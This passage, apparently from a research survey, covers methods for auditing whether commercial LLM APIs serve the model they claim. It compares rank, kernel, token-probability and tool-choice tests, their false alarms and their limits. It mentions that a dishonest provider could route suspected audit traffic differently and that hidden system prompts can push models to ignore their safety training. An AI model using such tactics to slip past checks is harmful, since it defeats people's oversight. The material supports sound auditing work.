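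The rank test reduces every reply to one number, so it can't detect a difference that leaves the distribution of those numbers unchanged for each prompt.

### False alarms from software and settings

A service can run the right model and still produce different text. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) lists several causes of such differences when the prompt, weights and decoding settings are fixed, including how the server groups requests and rounds numbers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five inference engines, the programs that run a model, while keeping the rest of the system the same.

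Cai and colleagues tried to avoid random sampling by always taking the most likely next token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs of commercial services still never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies of the models. They also point out that comparing outputs position by position can find a large distance between two installations of the same model, so a test may reject a service because its software differs, even if the model is the same.

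When Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model on one service, the kernel test, which compares characters position by position, rejected in every trial, while the rank test rejected in only 19 per cent. The service had dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 21 per cent.

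Providers also choose different sampling temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) raised the rejection thresholds so that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would pass. With 200 requests, position matching and the rank test then had zero power against a 10 per cent substitution. The kernel test had only two replies per prompt in this comparison, but in a separate check with ten per prompt it still had zero power, even against a 25 per cent substitution.

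Their own test looks for unusual individual replies:

1. Measure how surprising each reply is to the trusted copy, compared with what that copy would expect of its own output, in standard deviations.
2. Adjust the copy's temperature until these scores balance around zero across the whole batch. This absorbs most changes in settings, which shift all the replies together.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
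4. Reject if the count exceeds the threshold set from the legitimate configurations.

When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test, using 200 requests, detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. This agrees with the earlier argument that searching individual outputs is more efficient when only a few are faulty. But when replies were long, the test hardly ever detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release, even when that deployment answered 25 per cent of requests.

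On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. They based this classification on the providers' documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so they couldn't confirm it.

### Comparing single tokens and tool choices

An auditor can make small changes in a model easier to find by asking for a much simpler output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model has more than one top choice for the next token, since a slight change in the model can break the tie. They report that their method costs about 30 times less than existing ones.

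*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that when a service also returns token probabilities, the probabilities for a single token can reveal one step of fine-tuning. *DiFR* (2025) discusses checks that fix the random seed. This makes generation nearly deterministic, so these checks allow much less variation than a comparison of distributions does.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools a model chooses. Each of 20 tasks offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and the auditor gives each task to the model 50 times. The kernel is again exact match, applied to the task and choice together. Each task has only about four to six possible outcomes, so repeats are common. The kernel is characteristic on this finite set of choices, but it can't detect changes in the text if the tool choices stay the same.

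The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in a set of 36. Position matching and the rank test did too, so this experiment showed no advantage in power. Its advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues added a hidden system prompt (an instruction the provider puts before the user's request) to five models without changing the models themselves. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly identified as different.

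| Hidden system prompt | Position matching | Rank test | Tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are false alarms only if the question is whether the weights have changed. A hidden prompt can also change how safely a model behaves. Both text-based tests reliably detected hidden prompts that Zhu and colleagues added to encourage models to ignore their safety training. An auditor who needs to find such prompts needs a test that is sensitive to system prompts.

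### What a rejection or a pass means

Wang and colleagues also audited nine commercial endpoints. The tool-choice test accepted seven, the rank test two and position matching one. Nobody outside the providers knew which models were running, so the audit can't show which test was right. Five endpoints reported more prompt tokens than the auditors had sent, which suggests hidden system prompts. The tool-choice test accepted four of these five.

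According to *KBF* (2026), a rejection means that the endpoint is inconsistent with the reference under the tested conditions. It doesn't identify the cause or prove misconduct. A pass applies only to the prompts and period tested, because a provider can change models later. A dishonest provider could also treat suspected audit requests differently from ordinary requests. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that resemble normal traffic and replacing them often.

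Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined provider. They suggest secure hardware that certifies which model is running. The hardware reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent under heavy load in their trial, but the provider has to agree to use it.

The size of a difference also does not show how much harm it does. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the position-matching distance and the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart by this measure even though both solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

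Tests of resellers showed the opposite problem. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official service on competition mathematics problems, yet position matching did not detect a difference on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result, but a wrong final answer may change very few characters in a long solution.

A test that confirms a model's identity can also miss a large drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. It correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical questions was about 37 per cent there, compared with 84 per cent at the official service. They suspect that the resellers reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.
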